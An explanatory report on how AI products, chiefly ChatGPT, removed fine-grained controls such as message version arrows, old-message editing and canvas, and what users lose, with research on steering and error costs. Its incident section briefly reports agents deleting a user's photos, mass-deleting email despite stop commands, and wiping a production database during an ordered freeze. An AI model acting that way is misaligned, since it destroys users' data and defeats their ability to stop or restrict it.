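# What users lose when AI products remove fine-grained controls

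## What counts as a fine-grained control, and what remains without it?

A fine-grained control lets a user change part of what a system does or produces without stopping or discarding the rest. Word processors and spreadsheets consist largely of such controls. In AI products, the usual examples are editing an earlier message in a chat, redirecting an agent while it works, and overriding one part of what it does. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, files or a command line to carry out a task in several steps. Some AI products have removed such controls. At the extreme, the user is left with an accept-or-abort interface and can only accept the system's action or result whole, refuse it, or stop it.

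Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a week in Portugal, and it proposes a ten-step plan: a flight to Lisbon, an airport transfer, a hotel, a museum ticket, a train to Porto on Friday, a hotel in Porto, a river tour, a dinner, a train back and the flight home. Only the sixth step is wrong, because the Porto hotel booking starts on Thursday, a night before the user arrives. Once the user approves the plan, the agent makes the bookings one after another, a process called the run. What the user can do about the hotel depends on the product's controls, which differ in when they act and how much they change.

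| Control | When it acts | What the user does about the hotel | How much changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the request | Before the run | Rewrites the original instruction and has the agent plan again | Possibly all ten steps |
| Editing the plan | Before the run | Changes Thursday to Friday in step six | One step, and whatever depends on it |
| Steering: changing an agent's direction while it works, without ending the run | During the run | Tells the agent, while it is buying the train ticket, to start the hotel on Friday | Steps still to come |
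| Partial override: taking over or reversing one part while the rest continues | During or after the run | Accepts nine steps and books the Porto hotel personally | One step |
| Undo | After an action | Cancels the hotel booking | One action, if it is reversible |
| Branching: returning to an earlier point and continuing differently, with the first version kept | During or after the run | Goes back to step five and has the agent redo the rest | Everything after step five, in the new version only |
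| Accept or abort | At any point | Takes the trip with the wrong night, or gives it up | Everything or nothing |

An approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it, falls between these rows. Ten prompts, one for each booking, give finer control than a single prompt for the whole trip, since the user can refuse the hotel and keep the train. But a user who refuses a Thursday booking can't use the prompt to change it to Friday.

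"Without discarding the rest" also needs a qualification, because steps depend on each other. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) sets the goal of letting users refine one part of a plan while the system limits the knock-on changes. But if the river tour is tied to the hotel's pick-up time, changing that time means moving the tour too. PISTA, an experimental spreadsheet agent built and tested in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), handles this by branching. When an edit alters a calculation that later steps rely on, the agent regenerates those steps from the edited point and keeps the original sequence, so the user can switch between the two and compare.

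Finer controls tend to take more mental effort to use. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes intervention as a third option between shutting a system down and letting it run, and ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort. The driver of a self-parking car who sees small children coming can pause it until they have passed, which takes one decision. Taking the wheel to steer around the soil at the foot of a tree takes more effort, and telling the system to turn sooner takes still more, because the driver has to predict what the changed setting will do. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users. Still, it suggests that products keep "stop" when they lose subtler controls because it is easy to build and easy to understand.

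### Control and visibility

Seeing what a system is doing differs from being able to change it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in sorting 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure. "Limited visibility" (38 incidents) covers cases in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do next. "Insufficient control" (81 incidents) covers cases in which users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain it. The counts reflect what reached the press and the incident databases, so they don't show how common either problem is.

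Two of the incidents show that users need both to see what an agent is doing and to be able to stop it. A user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs was gone. A stop button would have been little use, because the user had no reason to press it. In the other incident, an alignment director at Meta saw at once that an agent built on the OpenClaw software was deleting her email in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

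Most designs treat showing users what an agent is doing and letting them intervene as separate features. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at 22 agent systems and found one recurring design pattern that displays the agent's reasoning, plans and actions, and another that lets the user interrupt or take over. They add that a displayed plan helps only if it matches what the agent does, and that too much detail can overwhelm the reader.

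To use a control with any confidence, people also need to see what the system did, have some idea of what a change will do, and know that they can undo a bad change. Before building the full version of PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues gave eight people a simpler tool that paused at every step and accepted corrections to that step alone. All eight found the corrections useful, but five hesitated to make any because they could not predict how an edit would affect later steps. Some also complained that they had no way to go back. The group was small and mostly from technical fields, but their reluctance makes sense given these needs. Designers use the word "affordance" for an action that an interface both allows and shows to be possible, so a control hidden three menus down hardly qualifies.

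### Asking again in words

Most real products let users do more than accept or abort a plan, because they keep a text box. A user who sees that a hotel is booked for the wrong night can type "the Porto hotel should start on Friday" and wait for a new plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of a planning mode for spreadsheet agents, notes that some coding tools keep the plan on screen but that most do not let users edit it in place. The text box is therefore often the only way for users to change a plan they can read.

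Editing a date directly and asking an agent to change it can produce the same result. But a date field lets the user pick both the step and the new value, while an agent given a sentence has to work out which step the user means and what else should change as a result. It may fix the date. It may also find a different hotel, or move the train to Thursday so that the two match, which roughly satisfies the request but ruins the trip. The user then has to reread all ten steps to find out what changed. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar spiral in programming, in which users reject a result, add further requests and see new misunderstandings appear. The paper calls for agents to stop when a real choice arises, rather than force users to accept or reject the finished work. Better models will misread fewer requests, but a user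 who needs to be sure that nothing else changed will still have to check.

Written instructions are weaker still when the user wants to rule something out. In 2025 a company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze, and it deleted the production database anyway. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against other requests. Withholding a permission blocks the action regardless of how the agent weighs those requests.

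Still, asking for a change in words has advantages. Users don't need to know where a setting is, and one sentence ("make everything a day later") can replace ten edits. People also seem to like it. *Waypoint* (2026) tested a tool in which programmers could comment on parts of a coding agent's plan or edit the plan themselves. Of 67 interventions, 56 were comments and only two were direct edits of the plan. That count weighs against the idea that users miss direct editing most. Being able to point at a part may matter more than being able to rewrite it by hand, since a comment attached to step six at least makes clear which step it concerns. *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, also takes guidance in words. It shows the resulting revision as a proposed local change to the plan, which the user can check before it takes effect.

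### The dispute of 1997

The argument over how much to hand to software is older than today's agents. Its best-known early statement is a debate between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, held at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is an edited transcript of that debate.

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects by pointing, see the effect at once, and can reverse each small step. His demonstration was a film browser that showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, with sliders that removed long or old films as the user dragged them. He argued that people who can see and predict what their actions will do feel in control and are willing to take responsibility for the outcome. He worried that talk of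 intelligent agents blurred that responsibility and led designers to neglect the interface. He repeated an AI researcher's story about planning systems, in which the designers deliver a system, the users say they really want to change certain parameters, and the designers admit they never included that option.

Maes thought sliders would not be enough. She argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a chart, that most new users had no training, and that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. She compared an agent to a travel agent who buys a ticket knowing the client's preferences, and to a car mechanic. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would want someone else to do it and did not mind giving up control of the details.

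Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, said that users must be able to bypass them, and held that users "must never feel out of control." One of her group's projects, Kasbah, let a student send an agent to sell a second-hand CD with an asking price of $12, a floor of $9 and two months to find a buyer. The student specified these limits before the agent started, as settings rather than requests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as what the user saw stayed predictable.

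They disagreed mostly because each had a different kind of task in mind. Maes said she had concentrated on applications where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her case for delegation does not automatically extend to agents that spend money and delete files, where mistakes can do more harm. But few people want to approve every click of a hotel booking, so her case against making users control every detail still applies.

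### Where "approve or veto" sits

Engineers who study automation describe degrees of delegation more exactly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate some functions more than others. A travel site that finds and ranks hotels but leaves the choice and the payment to the customer is highly automated in the first two functions and very little in the other two.

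They used a ten-level scale for the choice of action, based on Sheridan's earlier work with William Verplank. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, which aviation researchers call management by consent. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the human finds out afterwards or not at all.

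"Approve or veto" falls at levels 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) places approval closer to full autonomy. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The collaborator can freely modify the agent's work and take it over at any point. The approver, one level from the top, is involved only when the agent hits a failure, a risky moment or an action that needs consent. The observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

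Neither scale fully captures how finely the user can intervene. Two AI travel agents can both be rated level 5 even if one only asks the user to approve the whole trip and the other lets the user change any step before approving it. The difference is in the product around the model, which a company can change in an update. Feng, Kim and colleagues wanted regulators to protect such features because developers might drop them for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test.

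If a company removes fine-grained controls, the most obvious loss is that errors become harder to correct. Fixing a wrong night used to take one edit, but now the user needs a new plan and has to reread all ten steps, so some users will put up with the mistake. Over time, people who repeatedly find that nothing they do changes the result may also stop trying even where they could succeed, a pattern that psychologists call learned helplessness. And a user who no longer adjusts the plan may be less likely to notice that the agent is misbehaving, for instance by buying travel insurance that nobody asked for. All three are hypotheses about people as much as about software, and there are reasons to doubt them. Users may ignore the finer controls, or get only a feeling of being in charge from them. They may also make the trip worse, for instance by changing a date that the agent had right.

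## Which AI products have removed such controls, and why?

OpenAI made nearly all the removals that have a firm date. Its *ChatGPT release notes* give dates for many changes to its chat product, and users have reported others on the company's Developer Community, a public forum. Because most of the dated examples come from one company, they can't show whether OpenAI removes controls more often than its competitors. The forum is also biased, because people post when they lose a control they used, while those who never used it don't post about its removal. The posts are good evidence of what disappeared and what work it interrupted, but not of how many users minded.

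Five of the nine changes in the table concern fine-grained controls. The other four concern settings for a whole answer, such as which model writes it and how long the model reasons before answering. The table excludes changes that only hide information, such as Claude Code's hiding of file names.

| When | What users lost | What they kept | OpenAI's reason | Decision, test or bug | What happened next |
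|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Older models in ChatGPT's model picker | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, for paying users | One simpler system | Decision | The picker returned the same month |
| 10 January 2026 | Some of the reasoning time behind three settings | The settings themselves | Users prefer faster answers | Decision for two settings, mistake for the third | OpenAI restored the third on 4 February |
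| About 19 February 2026 | Arrows between versions of a message, on some accounts | Editing, retrying, branching into a new chat | None published | Probably a test | The arrows came back, then went again |
| Spring 2026 | Editing any message except the latest | Editing the latest message, branching into a new chat | None published; users mention faster loading | Decision | OpenAI lifted the limit |
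| 28 May 2026 | Canvas, in GPT-5.5 | Editable blocks inside the chat | The blocks do the same job | Decision | Other editors followed |
| 10 June 2026 | The "Light" level of reasoning | The other levels | Simpler choice | Decision | A slider followed in August |
| 20 August 2026 | Arrows, once the page reloaded | Editing, branching into a new chat | None published | Probably a side effect of faster loading | A version list replaced the arrows |
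| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to deeper reasoning, for Plus and Pro subscribers | Choosing the level by hand | None published | Decision | Still in force in late October |
| 2026, exact date unclear | Branching from a mid-run instruction in Codex | Steering | None published | Probably a design limit | Unknown |

### The version arrows

When a ChatGPT user edits an earlier message, or asks for a second answer to it, ChatGPT keeps the first version. For years, a small counter by the message, such as 1/2, had left and right arrows for moving between versions. Each version had its own continuation, so one chat could hold a tree of conversations. Someone planning a trip could ask for three nights in Lisbon, edit the message to say four, and switch between the two itineraries.

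Around 19 February 2026, ChatGPT's message version arrows disappeared from some accounts. Users in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, the forum thread that collected the first complaints, wrote that switching browsers, clearing caches and opening private windows made no difference. Several had lost the arrows on their paid account but still had them on a free one, while one free user had lost them when a friend with a subscription had not. The difference therefore lay in the account, not in the browser or the price of the plan.

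The arrows also disappeared from old chats. Search still found text from the hidden versions, but clicking a result did not open them. One user in the thread went back to ask a follow-up question about an earlier reply, and could then no longer read an answer that ChatGPT's Pro model had taken 38 minutes to generate.

OpenAI replied in the thread once, on 20 February, saying that the arrows still appeared in its own test and asking which models and platforms had the problem. By mid-March the thread had 83 comments and no second reply from OpenAI. Meanwhile, OpenAI's support desk gave users inconsistent answers. According to *Support Can’t Restore 1/2 Version Arrows*, support told one user that the arrows were "not available in the current ChatGPT web experience for affected accounts" and that this was "expected behavior at this time." It told another that moving between versions "isn't a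 currently documented ChatGPT feature." It asked a third for network logs and a screen recording, as if investigating a bug, and passed a fourth user's case to specialists on 1 March and to support engineers on 10 March.

Several users suspected that a chatbot had written some of these answers, so they are weak evidence of what the company intended. A test is still the most likely explanation, because the arrows appeared and disappeared depending on the account. In *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?*, a forum member reported finding switches in ChatGPT's code that turn on editing and branching features for some groups of users. The support staff who asked for logs may not have known about a test.

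The last post in *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* announces, without giving a date, that the arrows are back. By May they were missing again for some users. In *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, j_dub asked for their return. A respondent who signed as Mark G. and gave no job title replied that Chrome still showed the arrows, while Microsoft's Edge browser offered to branch into a new conversation instead. A repost under the same title (2026) dates that reply to 13 May. Another user answered with a screenshot of Chrome without the arrows. Mark G. then wrote that the feature, which people had used for years, did not seem to have been officially released and was likely still in internal testing.

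### The limit on editing

That spring OpenAI also restricted message editing. *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* opens with a post, written five hours after an update, complaining that users could now edit only their latest message. This change was deliberate, since OpenAI documented it. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, someone took the limit for a bug, and another member replied with a link to the editing section of OpenAI's help page on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only* summarises the page as allowing users to edit only the most recent message and retry only the most recent response. OpenAI had not announced the change in a blog post or in the app. The exact day is uncertain, but the help page covers GPT-5.4, so it can't predate that model's release on 5 March.

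Users could still change something five messages back by branching into a new chat from an earlier reply. OpenAI had added that option in September 2025 "by popular request", as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade* reported. The limit therefore removed less than the angrier posts suggest, but each return to an earlier point now created a separate chat. One user who invents fictional worlds with ChatGPT reported a chat list "filled to the brim with branches."

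Some users who complained threatened to move to Anthropic's Claude, where they could still edit earlier messages. Others wrote that they had avoided Google's Gemini because it let them edit only their last message. If they were right, OpenAI's change gave ChatGPT the same limit as Gemini.

The reason given for the limit comes only from users. One wrote in the same thread that the aim was apparently "increased speed in loading conversations", and others repeated it, mostly to say that they would rather wait. AI Productivity guessed instead that the newer models imposed the limit. That is unlikely, because a user in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* could still edit freely in the mobile app as long as it wasn't updated. An old app would not have helped if the models imposed the limit.

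OpenAI later lifted the limit. It rewrote the same help page for GPT-5.5, which became the default model on 5 May. The new version, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, reads: "You can edit any of your messages and retry any ChatGPT response." The page isn't fully reliable, since it also lists a "Nerdy" personality that OpenAI had announced it was dropping in March. But the complaints from August onwards are about lost versions, not locked messages, which suggests that editing had come back.

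### Faster loading

On 20 August 2026 the arrows vanished again. According to *Urgent regression* (2026), they appeared when a user edited a message but were often gone after the page reloaded. The next day OpenAI announced that ChatGPT on the web now loaded long conversations in smaller sections. This change may have caused the problem, because a page that loads only part of one branch may lack the information about other branches that it needs to show the arrows.

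Users' workarounds fit this explanation. One user got the arrows back by adding a short suffix to the chat's web address, and another by generating an image in the chat and reopening the chat from the image library. In *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a third user found that prompt navigation returned after they scrolled to the top. OpenAI has not confirmed the connection, but the timing and the workarounds make it likely that faster loading broke the arrows in August. They also make users' explanation for the spring limit more plausible.

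The hidden versions were still on OpenAI's servers. In February, users thought exporting their data saved only the version on screen. In August, one user discovered that the export's data file includes the other versions, though its web page doesn't, and recovered everything in two minutes by giving the file to a model. Another warned that the data file becomes unreadable when the export is very large. A user who didn't know about the export had copied a passage into an Outlook draft before editing a message, for fear of losing the original, and had become wary of editing at all.

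When another fault removed the edit button from the first message of each chat, a user in *ChatGPT's first message Edit button and edited conversation gone (restored Sept 13)* suggested working around it by opening every chat with "Hi" and putting the real request in the second message.

Around September OpenAI replaced the arrows with a version history. *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* reports that users can still edit a message, but going back to another version creates a new chat. Temporary chats, which stay out of the chat history unless the user saves them, have no versions. The user who started the thread had kept discussions of a book's 20 chapters in a single chat by editing the opening message once for each chapter. Under the new design that could take 20 chats. The user accepts that the change makes ChatGPT faster and asks only for a setting to choose between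 the two designs.

That is how editing works now, according to users' reports. OpenAI has published little about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the latest version of the help page that once described the edit limit, had no section on editing at the end of October 2026. The release notes mention neither the arrows nor the limit, although they include changes as minor as the Android sidebar showing up to eight recent conversations. Support may have been right, in a narrow sense, that the arrows were undocumented, which also meant that OpenAI could remove them without having to correct any help pages.

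### The end of canvas

Canvas was a panel in ChatGPT where users could edit a document or code directly and have the model work on the same text. A user could fix one sentence by hand and leave the rest alone.

OpenAI removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking on 28 May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It explained that users could now write and code inside ChatGPT's ordinary answers, using writing blocks and code blocks, which are sections of an answer that users can edit in place. Paying users could keep canvas for a while by choosing an older model.

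Eleven days later OpenAI gave writing blocks a full-screen editor and fixed undo and redo. In September it added Pages, a shared document editor, and in October Slides, where users can change text, images and charts or ask ChatGPT to do it. Both are for Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. Of all the removals, this one is the closest to an ordinary product replacement, because users could still edit directly after canvas ended, although they had to learn a new place to do it and some of the better editors cost more.

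### Models and reasoning time

A model picker is a coarse control because it changes which model writes the whole answer, but its removal drew some of the loudest complaints. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the new ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system" that combined the best of its previous models. It removed the older models from the picker, though paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI restored the wider choice the same month, and GPT-4o, one of the older models, stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

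OpenAI has since removed much of the automatic system, giving users back the decision of when to use reasoning. In December 2025, it stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching free users to a reasoning model, "to maximize choice", but still let them select reasoning themselves. In September 2026, it did the same for subscribers to Plus and Pro, two of its paid plans, and removed a related setting, Higher intelligence, from the web version. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes.

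A company can also keep a setting but make it do less. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning time for the Standard and Light settings, saying "we observed users prefer faster responses." The same update mistakenly reduced it for the Extended setting too, and OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who picked Extended got less reasoning than before. Users can't easily notice such a change, and those who did could only suspect it, because a worse answer may have many causes.

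In June OpenAI dropped the Light level and renamed Standard to Medium and Extended to High. It presented the changes as a simplification. In August it added a slider for choosing how much thought goes into an answer.

OpenAI gives more notice when it retires a model than when it withdraws a control. In May 2026 it announced that it would remove the reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT in August, 90 days later, and it has said that models will generally stay for 90 days after a successor comes out. The retirements of GPT-4o and o3 also did not affect OpenAI's API, which developers use to call its models from their own software, so developers who depended on GPT-4o could keep using it after ChatGPT users lost it. Users who depended on the arrows got neither a 90-day notice period nor continued access through the API.

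### What the reasons have in common

Most of the reasons OpenAI has given for removing controls are speed, simplicity or replacement by something newer, and all three are plausible. Opening long conversations faster helps everyone who reads them, including the many people who have probably never edited a message, and a shorter menu helps anyone who doesn't know what "Extended" means.

OpenAI published a usage figure for only one of the changes discussed here, which concerned permission to use personal data. From 14 September 2026, people who newly connected their health records to ChatGPT got the default permission setting, under which ChatGPT asks only before sensitive actions. OpenAI justified this by reporting that more than 70% of its Health users had already chosen not to be asked every time. Without a comparable figure for the arrows, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed a control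 that hardly anyone used or one that many people relied on.

In a Discord message reposted on the forum, one user also argued that OpenAI wanted to stop people from generating answer after answer until a model produced something its safety training should have prevented. Nothing OpenAI has published supports this. There is also evidence against it, because users who lost the arrows in February could still generate new answers and were only unable to return to old ones.

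### Going back in Codex

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a new control can interfere with an old one. Programmers can steer Codex by sending it instructions during a run, a feature OpenAI advertised when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

In *Codex update is a terrible regression*, a user reports trying to return to an earlier instruction and continue differently from there. Codex blocked the attempt with the message "the selected prompt is a steer and cannot be branched independently." The user objected that every typed message is part of the conversation and that developers should be able to return to any of them. They also complained that retries and rollbacks fill the history with unwanted branches.

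This is one complaint, and OpenAI did not reply to it. The error message suggests a known limit more than a fault, and the reason for the limit is probably technical. An ordinary prompt arrives between runs, but an instruction sent during a run may arrive when the agent has changed three files out of five. To branch from that moment, Codex would need a record of the half-finished work as well as of the conversation. The user can presumably go back to the prompt that started the run, but the agent then has to redo everything it did correctly before the redirection.

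### Controls added in the same period

OpenAI added many finer controls while it was removing others. In November 2025, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT*, it let users add information to a long-running query without starting over. In December it split ChatGPT's tone into separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists. On 10 February 2026, about nine days before the arrows first disappeared, it gave users more control over deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT searches many sources and writes a report. Users could edit the research plan before the work began and change its direction while it was under way. OpenAI later offered the same kind of control over deep research in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that it launched in July.

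OpenAI has also added controls. In March GPT-5.4 Thinking began to show a plan before it answered, so that users could redirect it mid-response. From May, programmers could redirect Codex and approve its actions from a phone, and in July Codex gained inline editing in the view that compares old and new code. On 27 February OpenAI announced that web users could edit messages containing images instead of starting over, but soon afterwards it limited editing to the latest message.

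Most of these additions let users influence what happens next or change a finished document, whereas the arrows, the editing of old messages and the Codex branch let users go back. Favoring the first kind of control makes commercial sense if OpenAI expects people to hand over longer tasks, where a mistake in the first minute can waste the next thirty. But neither kind can replace the other. Being able to redirect a research report doesn't help a novelist who wants to compare two openings. Comparing the number of additions and removals therefore shows only that OpenAI has no general policy of taking control away.

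### How much choice remained

None of the nine changes left users with a strict accept-or-abort interface. All of them kept the text box, so users could still ask for corrections in words, though this has drawbacks. Seven of the changes narrowed what users could choose, access or get from a setting. Of the other two, removing canvas mainly moved direct editing to another part of the product, and ending automatic switching mostly gave users a choice that ChatGPT had been making for them.

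Experiments in which people can only approve or refuse are therefore more restrictive than what ChatGPT's users have faced. The closest case is the temporary chat after the arrows were removed. Users can still rewrite a message and get a new answer, but they can't return to the old one, so they have to give up the first answer before knowing whether the second is better.

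## Why does it cost more to fix an error without partial edits?

For a first estimate, suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the user spots every error. On the ten-step trip to Portugal, with p = 0.95, all ten bookings are right in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). We can measure the work needed for a correct trip as the average number of steps the agent carries out, including repeats, before everything is right.

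A user who can only accept or reject the finished trip has to rerun all n steps to fix any error. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, a whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. Getting a good trip therefore takes 1/pⁿ runs on average, or n/pⁿ steps.

With a stop button, the user can stop the agent at the first error and start over. Let Eₖ be the expected number of steps the agent must run to get k correct in a row. It first needs k − 1 correct steps, then tries one more, which fails with probability 1 − p and sends it back to the beginning. So Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ, or Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p. Since E₀ = 0, Eₙ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ, which equals (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p).

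If the user can have the agent redo just the wrong step, each step takes 1/p tries on average and the total is n/p.

| What the user does about an error | Expected steps | 10-step task, p = 0.95 | 50-step task, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the result at the end and reruns everything | n/pⁿ | 16.7 | 650 |
| Stops at the first error and starts over | (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p) | 13.4 | 240 |
| Redoes only the wrong step | n/p | 10.5 | 53 |

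The difference is only a nuisance in a ten-step trip, but in a fifty-step trip, rerunning takes twelve times as much work as repairing. Rerunning with a stop button still takes more than four times as much. Without a stop button, the ratio of rerunning to repairing is 1/pⁿ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. It depends mostly on the expected number of errors in a run, n(1 − p), which is 0.5 for the ten-step trip and 2.5 for the fifty-step one.

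### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas count the agent's steps, not the user's time. A user who goes to lunch during a rerun may not care how many steps it takes, but still has to check the whole result again. Some steps also cost money. For example, rerunning the trip to fix one bad booking means cancelling nine good ones.

Reruns also help only if the agent might do better next time. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly and still got wrong when the conversation continued. Asking again in a fresh chat corrected none of them, while supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. These errors had already persisted through one retry, so ordinary errors should be easier to fix. But when a mistake recurs in every run, n/pⁿ is far too low an estimate. Redoing only the faulty step also fails, unless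 the user can enter the right value, as a date field allows.

Repairing one step can also force changes to later ones. Suppose the user corrects errors only at the end, and each correction makes the agent redo every later step. The expected number of steps is then n + n(n + 1)(1 − p)/(2p), or about 117 for the fifty-step task, compared with 53 for purely local repairs and 650 for full reruns. If the user instead corrects each error as it happens, the expected number falls back to 53, because there are no later steps to redo yet.

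Repairs may also damage unrelated steps. If each attempt breaks b other steps on average, the task takes n + n(1 − p)/(p − b) steps in total. Even with b = 0.5, or one broken step for every two attempts, the fifty-step task takes only about 56 steps. The total grows without limit as b approaches p, because each fix then creates nearly one new fault.

Image editing is much further from the ideal. *LEDGE* (2026) gave an image editor instructions stating exactly what was wrong with each failed picture. On a sample of 600 images, the editor fixed 37% of the failures, while generating a new picture fixed 16%. For pictures with the wrong number of objects, generating a new one worked about as well as editing. Some edits also broke a requirement that the original picture had met.

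Users also miss some errors. If they catch four out of five, a fifty-step result they accept is entirely correct only about 59% of the time. This figure is the same whether they rerun the whole task or repair individual steps, because either way they accept whatever looks right. Getting a correct result takes less work with partial repair, but the results users accept are no more likely to be correct unless they also check more carefully. They probably do, since there are 53 steps to check rather than 650.

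### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

In a chat, a mistake left in the thread can also make later answers worse, because the chat program sends the language model the whole thread at every turn. Typing a correction at the end leaves the mistake in the model's input, while editing the earlier message removes it, along with the replies that built on it.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", which is another method. With the old code in the thread, the model copied a setting from it into the new code and caused a bug. When the researchers removed the old reply, the new code was correct.

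In a test that comes close to comparing the two ways of correcting a model, Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When it got one wrong, Ni gave it a note presenting the correct answer as another participant's opinion. The model ended on the right answer 80% of the time if it started afresh with the note in its prompt, but only 23% of the time if its own wrong reasoning was still in the thread. Adding an explanation to the note raised these figures to 95% and 71%, so a user who can't edit a thread gets better results by explaining a correction than by just stating it.

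But the earlier reasoning was also useful. When the model had been right and the note was wrong, the bare note led to a wrong answer 28% of the time without the earlier reasoning and 2% with it. Ni tested one model with its extended reasoning switched off.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so p was not constant. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and this happened with larger models too. Extended reasoning seems to help with some tasks, as reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Information carried from one step to the next seems particularly fragile. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks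 of text disrupted a running counter far more than the work within each step.

Language models perform worse when they receive a request in pieces over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Splitting the instructions explained little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their performance. In conversation, the models guessed at missing details, gave full answers too early and then built on those answers.

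In a variation especially relevant to follow-up corrections, the simulated user restated everything in a single message at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59 to 77 points, still 14 points below the 91 it scored when given the same information in a fresh conversation. The simulated users were adding details rather than correcting errors, so the result is only indirect evidence about corrections. The problem also depends on the task. Translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no drop, because new sentences didn't change the translation of earlier ones.

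Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on later models, accuracy fell by up to 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. Letting models look things up doesn't remove the loss either, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026).

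Li and colleagues also tested what removing a single reply would do. They took 157 failed conversations, replaced one earlier model reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model continue from there. In 48% of the conversations, at least one replacement turned failure into success. This estimate is generous because they tried about six replacements per conversation, while a user would have to guess which reply to remove, and because some failures would have disappeared in any second run. In a smaller control with one model, editing still beat an unedited rerun by about 8 points.

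Wiping all the earlier replies rescued 51% of failed conversations but ruined 15% of successful ones and worsened results on programming tasks. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of old replies often worked as well as the full text, but that deleting the whole conversation did much more harm. Both findings support a control that removes or corrects one message over a button that clears everything.

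Editing an early message in today's chat products falls between the 53-step and 117-step cases. It is closer to the 117-step case because it usually discards the good replies that followed along with the bad one. Branching into a new chat was also closer to that case when ChatGPT let users edit only their latest message.

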